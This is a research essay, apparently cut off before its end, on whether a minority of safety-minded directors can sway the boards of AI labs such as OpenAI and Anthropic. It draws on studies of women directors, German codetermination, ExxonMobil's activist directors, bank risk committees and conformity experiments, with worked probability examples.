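Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. According to Fortune (2026), other investors pointed out that he can therefore lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that this is uncommon. He said that boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

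Even a SpaceX board made up entirely of safety-minded directors would depend on Musk's consent. A cautious founder could still hold a model back, but the directors would then be only advisers. Anthropic's founders have less control over their board because their votes fill only three of its seven seats.

### What the directors could have done differently

The counterargument is that OpenAI's directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they rushed it, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

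More preparation would have given the directors a better case. The memo suggested people they might talk to, but Sutskever knew of no discussion about doing so. He did not speak to several of the people it named, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. An outside lawyer could have spent two weeks interviewing people, confirming some accusations and ruling out others. The directors could then have given staff and investors more than a sentence about candour.

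The directors also needed someone inside the company to explain the decision. Murati was the obvious person, since she had supplied much of the evidence and was taking over as chief executive. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and unwilling to tell her team how much she had contributed. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors had told Murati about the new job less than a day before the announcement. If they had asked for her public support first and she had refused, they could have found another successor or waited.

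Preparation means more people know about the plan. The directors kept it secret because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out, and his alleged effort to remove Toner suggests they had reason to worry. Microsoft might have told him if they had consulted it a week earlier. The directors probably couldn't have prepared the staff well and still taken Altman completely by surprise, but they could have done more in the final few days, particularly with Murati.

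Agreements made before a crisis would avoid some of this conflict. A lab could ask a major investor to promise not to hire its staff as a group for six months after a change of chief executive, and guarantee that employees' shares would be safe during a dispute. Microsoft might have refused such terms in January 2023, when OpenAI wanted its $10 billion, and the promise would not have bound other companies. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for him would have been OpenAI's people going to competitors, so he had a strong reason to make his offer.

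More directors might also have helped by persuading employees, rather than by adding votes. Employees who distrusted four little-known people might have listened to seven, especially if some were respected researchers who stood by the decision. Of the directors who signed it, only Sutskever worked at the company, and when he changed his mind, the others lost much of their credibility with staff.

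The most promising alternative is a narrower decision, such as delaying a model. If a board delays a model by six weeks, employees keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, so they have little reason to threaten to leave. In the earlier calculation, a delay that carried a 2% risk of mass departures would be worth making even if its benefits were fairly small. OpenAI's later history offers some support, since neither its safety committee's requests for delays nor its training pauses in 2026 are known to have caused a staff revolt. But management seems to have gone along with all of them. If a board ordered a delay or pause against the wishes of a determined chief executive, it would have to consider what to do if he refused, and could soon be back to deciding whether to dismiss him.

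## Whether findings about women directors apply to directors who share a concern

Most labs will probably have only a few safety-minded directors, so it matters whether a few can influence the rest. The main evidence that they can comes from studies of women directors, which may not apply here. Researchers counted those directors by sex, which colleagues can see and which doesn't change between meetings. Safety-mindedness, however, is a view that a director can hide, pick up from a colleague, or lose after a year of reassuring briefings.

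Women on a board can see how many of them there are, but directors who share a concern may not know about one another, because a concern can be hidden. The number who know they have allies may be much smaller than the number who are worried. Three directors with private doubts about a release may each keep quiet because they think they are alone. Something like this happened on the board where two women challenged management's projections and the men turned out to agree.

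On the other hand, the number of safety-minded directors, unlike the number of women, can grow without new appointments, because directors can persuade their colleagues to share the concern. Psychologists' experiments on minority opinion test that kind of influence more directly than studies that count women on boards.

### Which of Kanter's effects carry over

Kanter found that when a group has very few members of one type, each of them gets far more than a fair share of attention. The same should be true of safety-minded directors whose views are already public. Anyone at OpenAI can read Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk that people will lose control of AI, and his colleagues probably hear his questions with that in mind. A director who has never mentioned the subject doesn't get that attention until they first object.

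Kanter's second effect was that the majority draws a sharper line between itself and the token. The social divide should be weaker for safety-minded directors, who may have the same careers and friends as the executives. Christiano, for example, used to work at OpenAI. But their exclusion from information could be stronger. Men who left a lone woman out of their conversations gained little by it, while an executive who expects a director to oppose a launch has a reason to settle the plan with the other directors beforehand. Two more likely opponents would strengthen that reason, whereas Kanter expected larger numbers to make exclusion harder.

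Stereotyping differs the most between women directors and safety-minded directors. Colleagues are mistaken if they assume that all women think alike about an acquisition, but they can correctly expect a safety-minded director to object to a risky release, since that is what makes the director safety-minded. The danger is that, because they expect the objection, they stop learning anything from it.

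Suppose one proposed release in ten is dangerous, and a director objects to 90% of the dangerous ones. If the director also objects to 60% of the safe ones, a release that draws an objection has a 14% chance of being dangerous, only slightly above the original 10%. If the director objects to just 10% of the safe ones, that chance is 50%. A director known for a single issue therefore has to be selective to be persuasive.

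Adding directors who object as readily as the first helps only if they form their views separately. Suppose each director objects to 60% of safe releases, and one objection puts the chance that a release is dangerous at 14%. If three directors judge independently and all object, that chance rises to 27%. If they rely on the same briefing and always object together, it stays at 14%. When women directors disagreed openly, it mainly showed colleagues that they were individuals. Safety-minded directors who sometimes disagree with one another are more convincing when they agree, though they lose votes when they don't.

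Stereotyping was also the only one of the three effects that Hewstone and colleagues' study of universities supported. It therefore has the best evidence of the three, but it also changes the most when the minority shares a view instead of a sex.

### Employee representatives on German boards

Employee representatives on German boards are more like safety-minded directors than women directors are. They share an interest that their colleagues know about and that often conflicts with what management wants. They sit on the supervisory board, which can dismiss the executives, and Germany's codetermination laws give them different shares of the seats at different companies.

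| Type of company | Employees' share of seats | If employees and shareholders split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most smaller stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 | One third | Shareholders win |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders win |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | Shareholders win, because the chair breaks ties |
| Iron, coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half | Neither side has a casting vote |

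The date in the first row comes from a political compromise. In 1994 the German parliament abolished employees' seats at new stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but kept them at existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares companies founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. The two groups were otherwise similar, and the paper found no sign that owners had delayed founding a company to avoid the rule. This is much better evidence than comparing companies that chose their directors.

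Giving employees a third of the board seats made little difference to pay. The researchers estimated that it raised wages by between 0.4% and 2.3%. They could not distinguish these estimates from zero, but they could rule out an effect above 4%. Employees did not get a larger share of what the company produced. Investment did not suffer, although some economists had predicted it would. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, more buildings and equipment per worker.

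These results don't prove that the employee directors failed. In Germany, agreements between unions and employers' associations determine much of workers' pay across whole industries, so employee directors may not have tried to raise wages through the board. Most supervisory board votes are unanimous, perhaps because employee directors get concessions beforehand or because they see no point in opposing a majority that will win anyway.

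Surveys of directors help to choose between these explanations. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews research from several European countries, where employees usually have 20–40% of board seats. In Finland, 30% of employee directors thought they could improve working conditions, 15% thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategy. Swedish managing directors described employee directors as completely inactive when boards discussed strategy. The employee representatives usually said this was because management made strategic decisions elsewhere and only then brought them to the board.

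Safety-minded directors have most reason to fear that form of exclusion, because whether to train or release a frontier model is a strategic decision. Committees may not solve the problem either. France required some companies to add employee directors from 2013, and *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that these directors had limited access to board committees. It also found no effect on the companies' performance.

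A result from Finland is more encouraging. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that Finnish companies and employees negotiate the form of worker participation, which tends to produce information sharing and consultation instead of formal power. After the Finnish law took effect, productivity rose and wages increased slightly. This suggests that someone with little voting power can still be useful to a board that wants to listen, which may be relevant to OpenAI's non-voting observers. It is weaker evidence about boards that do not want to listen.

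### What changed when employees had half the seats

At German companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee directors hold half the board seats. They can't win a vote if the shareholders' side stays united, but they need only one shareholder director to vote with them. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, studied jobs at these companies during industry downturns between 1990 and 2008. Skilled and white-collar employees kept their jobs, while similar employees at companies without equal representation lacked this protection. In return, the protected employees earned about 3.3% less.

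Size might explain this, since a company with 5,000 employees differs from one with 1,000 in many ways. The researchers therefore compared companies just above and just below the threshold and repeated their tests with false thresholds, and the result held up. It suggests that directors with half the seats can change an important decision even when the other side has the tie-breaking vote, perhaps because shareholders' representatives prefer a bargain to a board that splits at every meeting.

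Unskilled manual workers at the same companies got no protection. Kim and colleagues found no unskilled manual workers among the employee directors and think this explains the lack of protection. If they are right, the employee directors protected people like themselves, not employees in general. Safety-minded directors could have similar gaps. Three directors who worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons may not vote to delay a model when the concern is that it is hard to monitor.

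It is less clear whether removing the tie-breaking vote gives employees more. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining cite an older study by Jan Svejnar, which found that equal representation, introduced in the iron, steel and mining industries in 1951, raised wages there by 6%. Svejnar used average wages for whole industries, so the difference between that rise and the 3.3% fall at other large companies is weak evidence that it does.

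### ExxonMobil after 2021

The best-known attempt to change a company's direction with a few new directors was at the oil company ExxonMobil. In January 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that wanted the company to prepare for a world that uses less oil, nominated four people for the board. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) reports that management campaigned against the nominees until the vote in May. Three of the four nominees won seats.

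Burri's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* lists Engine No. 1's three directors: Gregory Goff, who had run an American refining company; Kaisa Hietala, who had run the renewable products business of the Finnish refiner Neste; and Alexander Karsner, a strategist at Google's parent company. The board had 12 members, according to The Standard's *Hedge fund Engine No 1 secures one more seat on Exxon Mobil board*. Engine No. 1 had therefore reached the popular threshold of three directors with only a quarter of the seats.

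Some of the changes came before the new directors joined the board. By the day of the vote, ExxonMobil had added three other directors since January, which it acknowledged was a response to shareholder pressure. Fortune (2021) lists a former head of Malaysia's state oil company and an activist investor among them. ExxonMobil had also announced a low-carbon business with $3 billion to invest by 2025, and the previous December it had published a plan to cut emissions from its oil and gas production. Since none of Engine No. 1's nominees was on the board yet, management seems to have been reacting to the shareholder votes it might lose.

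After the election, Exxon also set a target of net zero emissions by 2030 for the operations it runs in the Permian Basin, its main American oilfield, and hired a finance chief and a head of low-carbon business from outside the company. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned about climate change, told Sustainable Investor that the new directors had "a material impact on Exxon's climate approach". He recalled that Exxon had refused to let even its largest investors meet the board.

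In December 2024, however, ExxonMobil announced that it would raise production in its main business, oil and gas, to the equivalent of 5.4 million barrels a day by 2030 (S&P Global, 2024). A year later it cut its planned low-carbon spending for 2025–2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion, or from about a sixth to about a ninth of the $167–194 billion in total capital spending it had planned for those years. Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Darren Woods, blamed weak customer demand and less help from governments. ExxonMobil had also sued two shareholders in January 2024 over a climate resolution they wanted to put to a vote.

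The company can still point to targets it has met. ExxonMobil (2025) expected to achieve its 2030 plans for emissions intensity four years early. But intensity measures emissions per unit of output, so a company can reduce it while producing more oil. A lab could similarly improve the safeguards on each model while training more dangerous models, faster.

The case is weak evidence that three directors changed the company's targets and left its strategy alone, though that may be roughly right. Nobody outside the board knows how the three voted, or what the company would have done without them. Oil prices rose, governments changed, and demand for hydrogen disappointed many companies whose boards had no such directors.

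It is also unclear how much the three directors disagreed with management. According to Fortune, Engine No. 1 mainly argued that ExxonMobil's board lacked people with experience in the energy industry. A director chosen for that experience could favour better-run oilfields and more oil. It is similarly unclear how much the Long-Term Benefit Trust's appointees at Anthropic disagree with management.

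Hietala and Karsner were still on the board in 2026, by then as the board's own nominees. ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that its 12 candidates received an average of 97.7% of the votes. The result doesn't show whether the two had persuaded their colleagues, been persuaded by them, or never disagreed with them much. Researchers who study women directors don't face this doubt, because they can count the women again five years later and know they are counting the same thing.

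### Risk officers and risk committees in banks

Banks have long employed risk managers to stop colleagues from taking dangerous risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They scored each bank every year on six measures of how much power its risk managers had and how closely its board watched them. The table gives the averages for 1995–2010.

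| Measure | Average |
| --- | --- |
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is one of the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay, as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average bank's | 43.9% |

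They combined the six into one index and compared it with each bank's "tail risk", meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis that followed. Over the whole period, when a bank's score rose, its tail risk tended to be lower the next year.

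A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would be wrongly credited with the effect of the bank's caution. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks did afterwards, as they might have if they chose their controls to match their risks. But further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

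The study is little help in deciding how many directors a board needs. It records whether a risk committee had at least one independent member with experience in finance, but does not test whether a second or third would have helped. Four of its six measures concern the risk officer, who is an employee and not a director. Because the index combines all six, it is impossible to tell whether an experienced director achieves anything when the risk officer is weak. The obvious lesson for a lab is that its directors should care about the pay and rank of the people who assess its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

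Banks also have an easier problem in one respect, because a bank that avoids a disastrous loan saves its own shareholders' money, so the risk officer and the shareholders eventually want the same thing. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. A risk officer at a lab might therefore lose an argument that one with the same evidence and rank would win at a bank.

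### Critical actors

The political scientists Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook doubt that counting women is the right place to start. In *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation* (2009), they distinguish a critical mass from critical actors, who start proposals or encourage others to do so, however many women there are. Critical actors can be men, and may hold much the same opinions as their colleagues, but they need less encouragement to act.

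A simple model shows why this matters on a board. It has four boards of seven directors, each with four who are worried about a release and three who will never oppose it. Each worried director will object after seeing a certain number of colleagues object. If that number is zero, the director will object alone. The last column shows the result if a director who will object alone replaces one of the three who will never object.

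| Board | Objectors each worried director needs to see first | Number who object | Number after the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 2 |

All four boards start with a worried majority, but only board A stops the release. On board B nobody will object first, and adding one director leads to five objections. Board C already has a director who will object first and needs a second such director. On board D even a second is not enough. The number of outspoken directors needed to change a board's decision depends on how willing the others are to follow, so each board may have a real threshold without any one number holding for boards in general. That could be one reason studies of women directors have found positive results at two, three and four women.

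The number of directors who share a concern still affects who becomes a critical actor. Ilya Sutskever was one in that he started the process that led to Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, but he was willing to go first only when he thought others would follow. Acting alone may also be easier in a parliament, where a member can often introduce a bill or speak in public, whereas a director usually has to object in private, using information from management.

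### The closest comparison to a lab's board

Employee representatives are probably the closest match to safety-minded directors. They have full votes, and the other directors know what they want, which often costs the company money. The research on them is also the most reliable, because the law decided which boards in the German study had them. The ExxonMobil case is closer in subject, since it involved a conflict between profit and long-term harm to the public, but it is a single company that was under pressure from several sources at once.

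Employee directors differ from safety-minded directors in two important ways. Employee directors have the backing of unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent staff in the workplace), which give them training, information and some power outside the boardroom. A safety-minded director may have no such support, and should find it harder to influence strategy. But employee directors can rarely persuade shareholders that higher wages are better than higher profits. A safety-minded director must persuade people who don't want a catastrophe either, and good evidence that one is likely could change their votes.

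Because these differences have opposing effects, the European evidence justifies moderate confidence that holding a third of the seats will not usually be enough to change a company's strategy. The German research on layoffs gives some reason to think that holding half the seats achieves more than holding a third, at least on an issue the directors care about personally. It gives almost no reason to prefer three directors to two or four. None of the employee groups in these studies had a majority, so the studies don't show whether four safety-minded directors out of seven would be enough at Anthropic.

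## What happens to a director who disagrees alone

Safety-minded directors can use their votes only if one of them objects first, and that director often won't know whether anyone else agrees. Psychology experiments since the 1950s suggest that one ally makes a lone dissenter much more willing to speak, and that a second ally adds less. If boards work the same way, adding a second outspoken director may matter more than adding a third.

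### Asch's experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) tested whether students would contradict a group that was plainly wrong. Seven to nine young men looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines was the same length. All but one were secretly helping Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

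People who match lines by length without any pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the rest of the group gave the same wrong answer, the 123 students in Asch's main series accepted it 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Some who gave in decided that the group must be right. Others suspected that everyone was following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Those who yielded all underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to doubt directors who are sure they would speak up.

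Asch also varied the number of people who opposed the student.

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Three opponents had nearly the full effect, and adding more made no clear difference. A director who disagrees alone on a board of fifteen may therefore feel about as much pressure as one on a board of five.

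Unanimity mattered much more. When the student had a partner who answered correctly, his error rate fell by three quarters, from about 37% to about 9%. The first partner therefore removed about 28 percentage points, and a second could remove at most another 9. In another version, the helpers began by answering correctly and then switched to the wrong answer one by one. The student almost always answered correctly as long as anyone agreed with him, and began to conform when he was alone.

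Even when the partner's answer was worse than the majority's, the student's errors fell to 9%. On a board, a director who opposes a launch for a poor reason might make it easier for another to oppose it for a good one. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, cites later experiments in which a mistaken dissenter also helped. But when Vernon Allen and John Levine asked people for opinions instead of facts in the 1960s, only a dissenter who shared the person's view made much difference. Decisions about AI risk involve both facts and opinions, so it is safer to assume that an ally has to share the director's view.

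Losing an ally can undo the benefit of having had one. In the first six rounds, 18 of 27 students who had a partner resisted the group completely. The partner then joined the majority, and the students conformed about as often as those who had never had any support. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, the students' errors rose less. This suggests that a director who resigns weakens a fellow dissenter's resolve less than one who stays and gives in, although resigning also removes a vote from the dissenter's side.

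### Changing other people's minds

Unlike Asch's students, who only had to report what they saw, a dissenting director also has to persuade others. In 1969 the French psychologist Serge Moscovici, with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, studied how a minority can do that. They showed groups of six people 36 blue slides and asked them to name the colour. Two people in each group were helping the researchers. When both called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.42% of the time. When the two helpers called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.25%. In groups without helpers, it was 0.25%.

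More than nine answers in ten were still correct, so the consistent pair had only a small influence. Even that is surprising, because they were wrong about something everyone could see. In a later experiment, Moscovici and Lage found that a single consistent dissenter had hardly any influence. People can put one person's odd answers down to bad eyesight or stubbornness, but two people who keep giving the same answer are harder to dismiss.

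Consistency in these experiments meant giving the same answer to the same question. A director can do this without opposing every launch, for example by calling a safeguard inadequate in March and again in June if nobody has improved it since.

A minority's influence may also take time to appear. Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies in 1994 and found that minorities had the most effect when people answered privately and on questions only indirectly related to the one in dispute. A show of hands on a launch is public and directly about the disputed question. A lone objector who loses that vote might still make colleagues more careful about the next model, without anyone noticing the influence.

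Some boards try to get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to argue the other side as a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared these role-players with sincere dissenters. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas, even compared with groups whose devil's advocate believed the argument. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original opinion. A chair who asks a loyal director to argue against a launch is therefore likely to get less from it than from a director who opposes the launch.

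Attempts to repeat Asch's main result have had mixed success. Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested British engineering, mathematics and chemistry students in 1980 and got one conforming answer in 396 trials. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 studies from 17 countries in 1996 and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. But when Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader ran the experiment in Switzerland in 2023, students gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. Paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%. When the students judged political statements instead of lines, 38% of their answers followed the group.

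### Why worried directors keep quiet

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that others hold the opposite one. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea, traces it to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s.

Jennifer Holloway describes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review a small public health group in Denver that wanted the city to legalise needle exchange, which can prevent drug users from spreading HIV. When the city council refused in the mid-1990s, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. The other eight were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but they sat through months of planning without saying so. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," the vice president, Mary Seawell, recalled. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed. The quarrel that followed began the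 group's collapse, though the group might have survived an earlier, smaller disagreement.

Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American companies for *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence in response to low firm performance* (2005). When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. They were then less likely to raise those concerns, and the board was less likely to change course.

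The problem was worse on boards whose directors had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. An AI safety researcher who joins a lab's board of executives may therefore find it hard to tell what the others think. The finding contradicts the common belief that close-knit groups are more likely to suppress doubts. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, told Holloway that he found this the most thought-provoking part of the research. He and the two researchers agree that social ties can either encourage people to voice doubts or discourage them, but nobody yet knows when each happens.

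Directors at an AI lab probably know even less about their colleagues' worries than directors of a struggling company, who can all see the falling profits and guess that others are concerned. An unreleased model's dangers are much less visible, and one director may have read a technical appendix that the rest skipped.

James Westphal suggested several remedies to Holloway, including telling boards about pluralistic ignorance and appointing devil's advocates. Nemeth's work casts doubt on whether devil's advocates produce good arguments, though they might still show a worried director that objections are welcome. Westphal also suggested that directors write down their concerns anonymously for the chair to read out, which deals with the problem more directly. If three directors write down the same doubt about a safeguard, the whole board learns that at least three people have it.

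### Warther's model

Directors may also keep quiet for fear of losing their seats, even when they have a good idea of what their colleagues think. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a board whose management can eject directors who oppose it. Each director has some private information about how well management is doing, and then votes. Directors who vote against management keep their seats only if there are enough of them to win the vote. Otherwise, management stays and removes them.

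A director who disagrees alone has to consider how the others will vote as well as the evidence. Even a director who is fairly sure that management is failing may still support it, because being right doesn't protect someone without enough allies on the board. Directors therefore oppose management openly only when the evidence is so bad that they expect others to have seen it too. Such a board usually looks passive, but it can still act in a crisis.

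Directors can stay silent even when most of them share a doubt, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to halt a release. A worried director thinks each of the other six has a 60% chance of being worried too, which makes the expected number of worried directors, including this one, between four and five. Directors who back a failed motion lose their seats, and each will back it only if it is more likely to pass than fail. The table shows how the motion's chances depend on what this director expects the others to do.

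| Chance that a worried colleague votes for the halt | Chance that the motion passes |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 5% |

A director who expects every worried colleague to vote for the halt should vote for it too. One who expects only half of them to do so should keep quiet, and so should any colleague who expects the same. The same directors with the same doubts can therefore settle into a habit of either speaking up or staying silent.

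A second ally helps at least as much as the first because these directors are afraid of losing, whereas the students in Asch's experiments were uncomfortable being alone. When worried colleagues are only 50% likely to vote for the halt, a firm promise from one colleague raises the motion's chance of passing from 26% to 47%, and a second promise raises it to 76%. One ally may be enough for directors who mainly dislike standing out, but those who fear for their seats need to be close to a majority.

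Warther's model describes what directors would do under his assumptions. It isn't based on records of real votes, and Jiang notes that most research on directors' dissent had the same limitation. Surveys do suggest the reluctance is real. The economist Nadya Malenko cites one from 1989, by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, in which 49% of directors said they felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. In Malenko's own model, however, pressure to conform can sometimes improve discussion, because a director who hates being outvoted has a strong reason to explain the problem to colleagues before the vote.

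### A launch vote with three private doubts

Suppose a board of seven has to approve a launch. A former aviation regulator, a machine-learning professor and a former ambassador each doubt the safety tests, but none of them knows that the others have doubts too.

The regulator speaks first and asks why the testers had only four days. The chief executive replies that automated tests ran for much longer, and the chair asks for other questions. The professor waits to see whether anyone else cares. The ambassador, who can't judge the technical point, takes the professor's silence to mean the answer was good. The launch passes by six votes to one, or unanimously if the regulator votes yes to avoid a fuss.

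Suppose the professor does speak up and says that the automated tests don't cover the attack that worried the testers most. The ambassador now has an expert to rely on and two colleagues who already object, and objects as well. The launch still passes by four votes to three if nobody else changes their mind. But one more changed vote would block it, so management has good reason to offer two more weeks of testing.

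Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the professor matters. The ambassador objects 20% of the time after hearing one objection and 80% of the time after hearing two. The chief executive never objects. Each of the other three directors, who initially had no doubts, has a 5% chance of turning against the launch after one objection, 10% after two and 20% after three. The board then rejects the launch less than 1% of the time if the professor stays silent and about 40% of the time if the professor speaks. The ambassador's objection has the larger direct effect on the vote, but the ambassador seldom objects unless the professor has spoken first.

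### How boards sideline a dissenter

A director who objects alone may have less influence afterwards. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Stanley Schachter placed a helper in discussion groups to disagree with everyone throughout. The others at first talked to the dissenter more and more, trying to change their mind, and the more close-knit groups then turned against the dissenter. When the groups filled committees, members tended to keep the dissenter off the important one and suggest them for the dullest. A second helper, who disagreed at first but let the group persuade them, did not get this treatment.

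James Westphal and Poonam Khanna found something similar among real directors in 2003, using a large survey and interviews. *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006) summarises their results. Some directors had taken part in changes that limited managers' freedom, such as altering a board's structure to reduce the chief executive's control. Directors at other companies then invited them to fewer informal meetings, asked for their advice less often, and were less likely to build on their comments. Pressure from large investors for tougher boards did not weaken these sanctions and may have strengthened them.

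The coldness came from other companies' directors, so it should matter most to people who sit on several boards or run a company themselves. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, probably has more to lose from it than Zico Kolter, whose reputation depends mainly on other researchers. This is a reason to appoint some directors from outside business, even though they may find it harder to tell what their colleagues are thinking.

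Companies may also filter out likely dissenters before they reach a board. Westphal and Stern found that managers who flattered, agreed with and did favours for their chief executive were more likely to get seats on other companies' boards. This behaviour partly offset the disadvantage faced by managers who lacked an elite background or belonged to a demographic minority. A board can therefore look diverse and still consist largely of people who got there by deferring to chief executives.

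On a lab's board, the simplest way to sideline a dissenter would be to settle the decision before the meeting, which can be done without breaking any rule. If the chief executive phones the other five directors on Sunday and they agree, nothing the dissenter says on Monday will change the result. Leaving a dissenter out of informal meetings, as happened to directors Westphal and Khanna studied, has much the same effect. Swedish employee directors had the same complaint about strategic decisions. Packed agendas can also leave little time for objections. In a 2026 survey reported by Diligent, which sells software to boards, 42% of directors wanted fewer presentations and more discussion.

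Late papers also weaken a dissenter, because an objection without details is easy to dismiss. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, an American railcar company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive. They had seen no documents about the price beforehand, and the Delaware Supreme Court later found them grossly negligent. Nobody there seems to have been trying to silence a critic, so the case shows that missing papers prevent scrutiny, but not how often managers withhold them on purpose. A director who receives a 200-page risk assessment the night before a vote has much the same problem, whatever the reason for the delay.

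Keeping a dissenter off committees does more lasting damage. Students in Schachter's experiment did this to a stranger within an hour, and French employee directors have had limited access to committees for years. At a lab, the safety committee matters most, and a majority could move a dissenter from it to the pay committee and call the change routine rotation.

Finally, a board can decline to renominate the director or press them to leave. Malenko mentions anecdotal evidence that directors who criticise management face retaliation and pressure to resign. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* cites a January 1997 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting one such complaint, from a longtime director of the electronics retailer Tandy who quit the board, saying he had been punished for criticising the chief executive. A recorded dissent can also affect a director's career at other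 companies.

This last threat differs between the two labs. Anthropic's Class T directors answer to the Trust, so they have less reason to fear management than the directors in Warther's model do, as long as the trustees support them. The members of OpenAI's safety committee depend more on their fellow directors, who can presumably remove them from it.

A director who stays silent can also lose colleagues' respect. Diligent cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 55% of 638 directors said that at least one colleague should be replaced. Among those directors, 41% complained of someone who contributed little to discussions, and 20% of someone whose manner harmed the board. *In praise of dissent*, written by an experienced director, reports that the most effective boards each had at least one constructive sceptic. But *Dissenting Directors* warns that dissent can be disruptive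 or have bad motives. Colleagues who exclude a director may sincerely believe that the director is a nuisance.

### How far student experiments apply to directors

Directors could be more likely to conform than Asch's students because they may have to get along for years, while the students would probably not have to work with the group again. But directors could also be less likely to conform because they can talk before a meeting, find out who agrees with them and arrange for someone to speak second, which Asch's students had no chance to do.

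Asch's students could see that the group was wrong, so agreeing with it was a mistake. But a director who is unsure about a biological risk may reasonably give weight to six colleagues who see no problem, especially if some of them know more biology. Their agreement adds very little evidence, though, if all six are relying on the same briefing or on one another's silence.

Experience does not seem to prevent this mistake, since Westphal and Bednar found that outside directors, who are experienced, misjudged their colleagues. *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* applies the same explanation to professional stock analysts, who may underestimate how many other analysts share their reservations about companies' plans to buy back shares. Technical knowledge might help more. The British science and engineering students who almost never conformed may have trusted their own measurements, and a machine-learning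 professor might also trust their own reading of a safety test.

*Too Unsafe to Monitor* examines how the chair's leadership, and disagreement between the board and the chief executive, affect how closely outside directors monitor management. A chair who asks each director in turn for their view of a launch makes it much more likely that a second director will back the first one to object. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president, so she would sometimes be inviting objections to her own plans.

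Nobody has run Asch's experiment on a real board, and the size of his effects is a poor guide to what would happen there. His finding that a single ally helps a dissenter is one of the more likely to apply to boards, because it appeared in several versions of the experiment and fits what women directors said about having a second woman on the board. But the finding is about willingness to speak, and two directors who speak up on a board of seven still need two more votes to stop a launch.

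## How often boards overrule executives

In a detailed study of board minutes, directors rejected or altered what management proposed in about one decision in forty. Executives may be able to safely ignore boards with that record, or they may have learned not to propose things the directors would reject. The figure also leaves out risks that nobody asks the directors to decide on.

### The Israeli minutes

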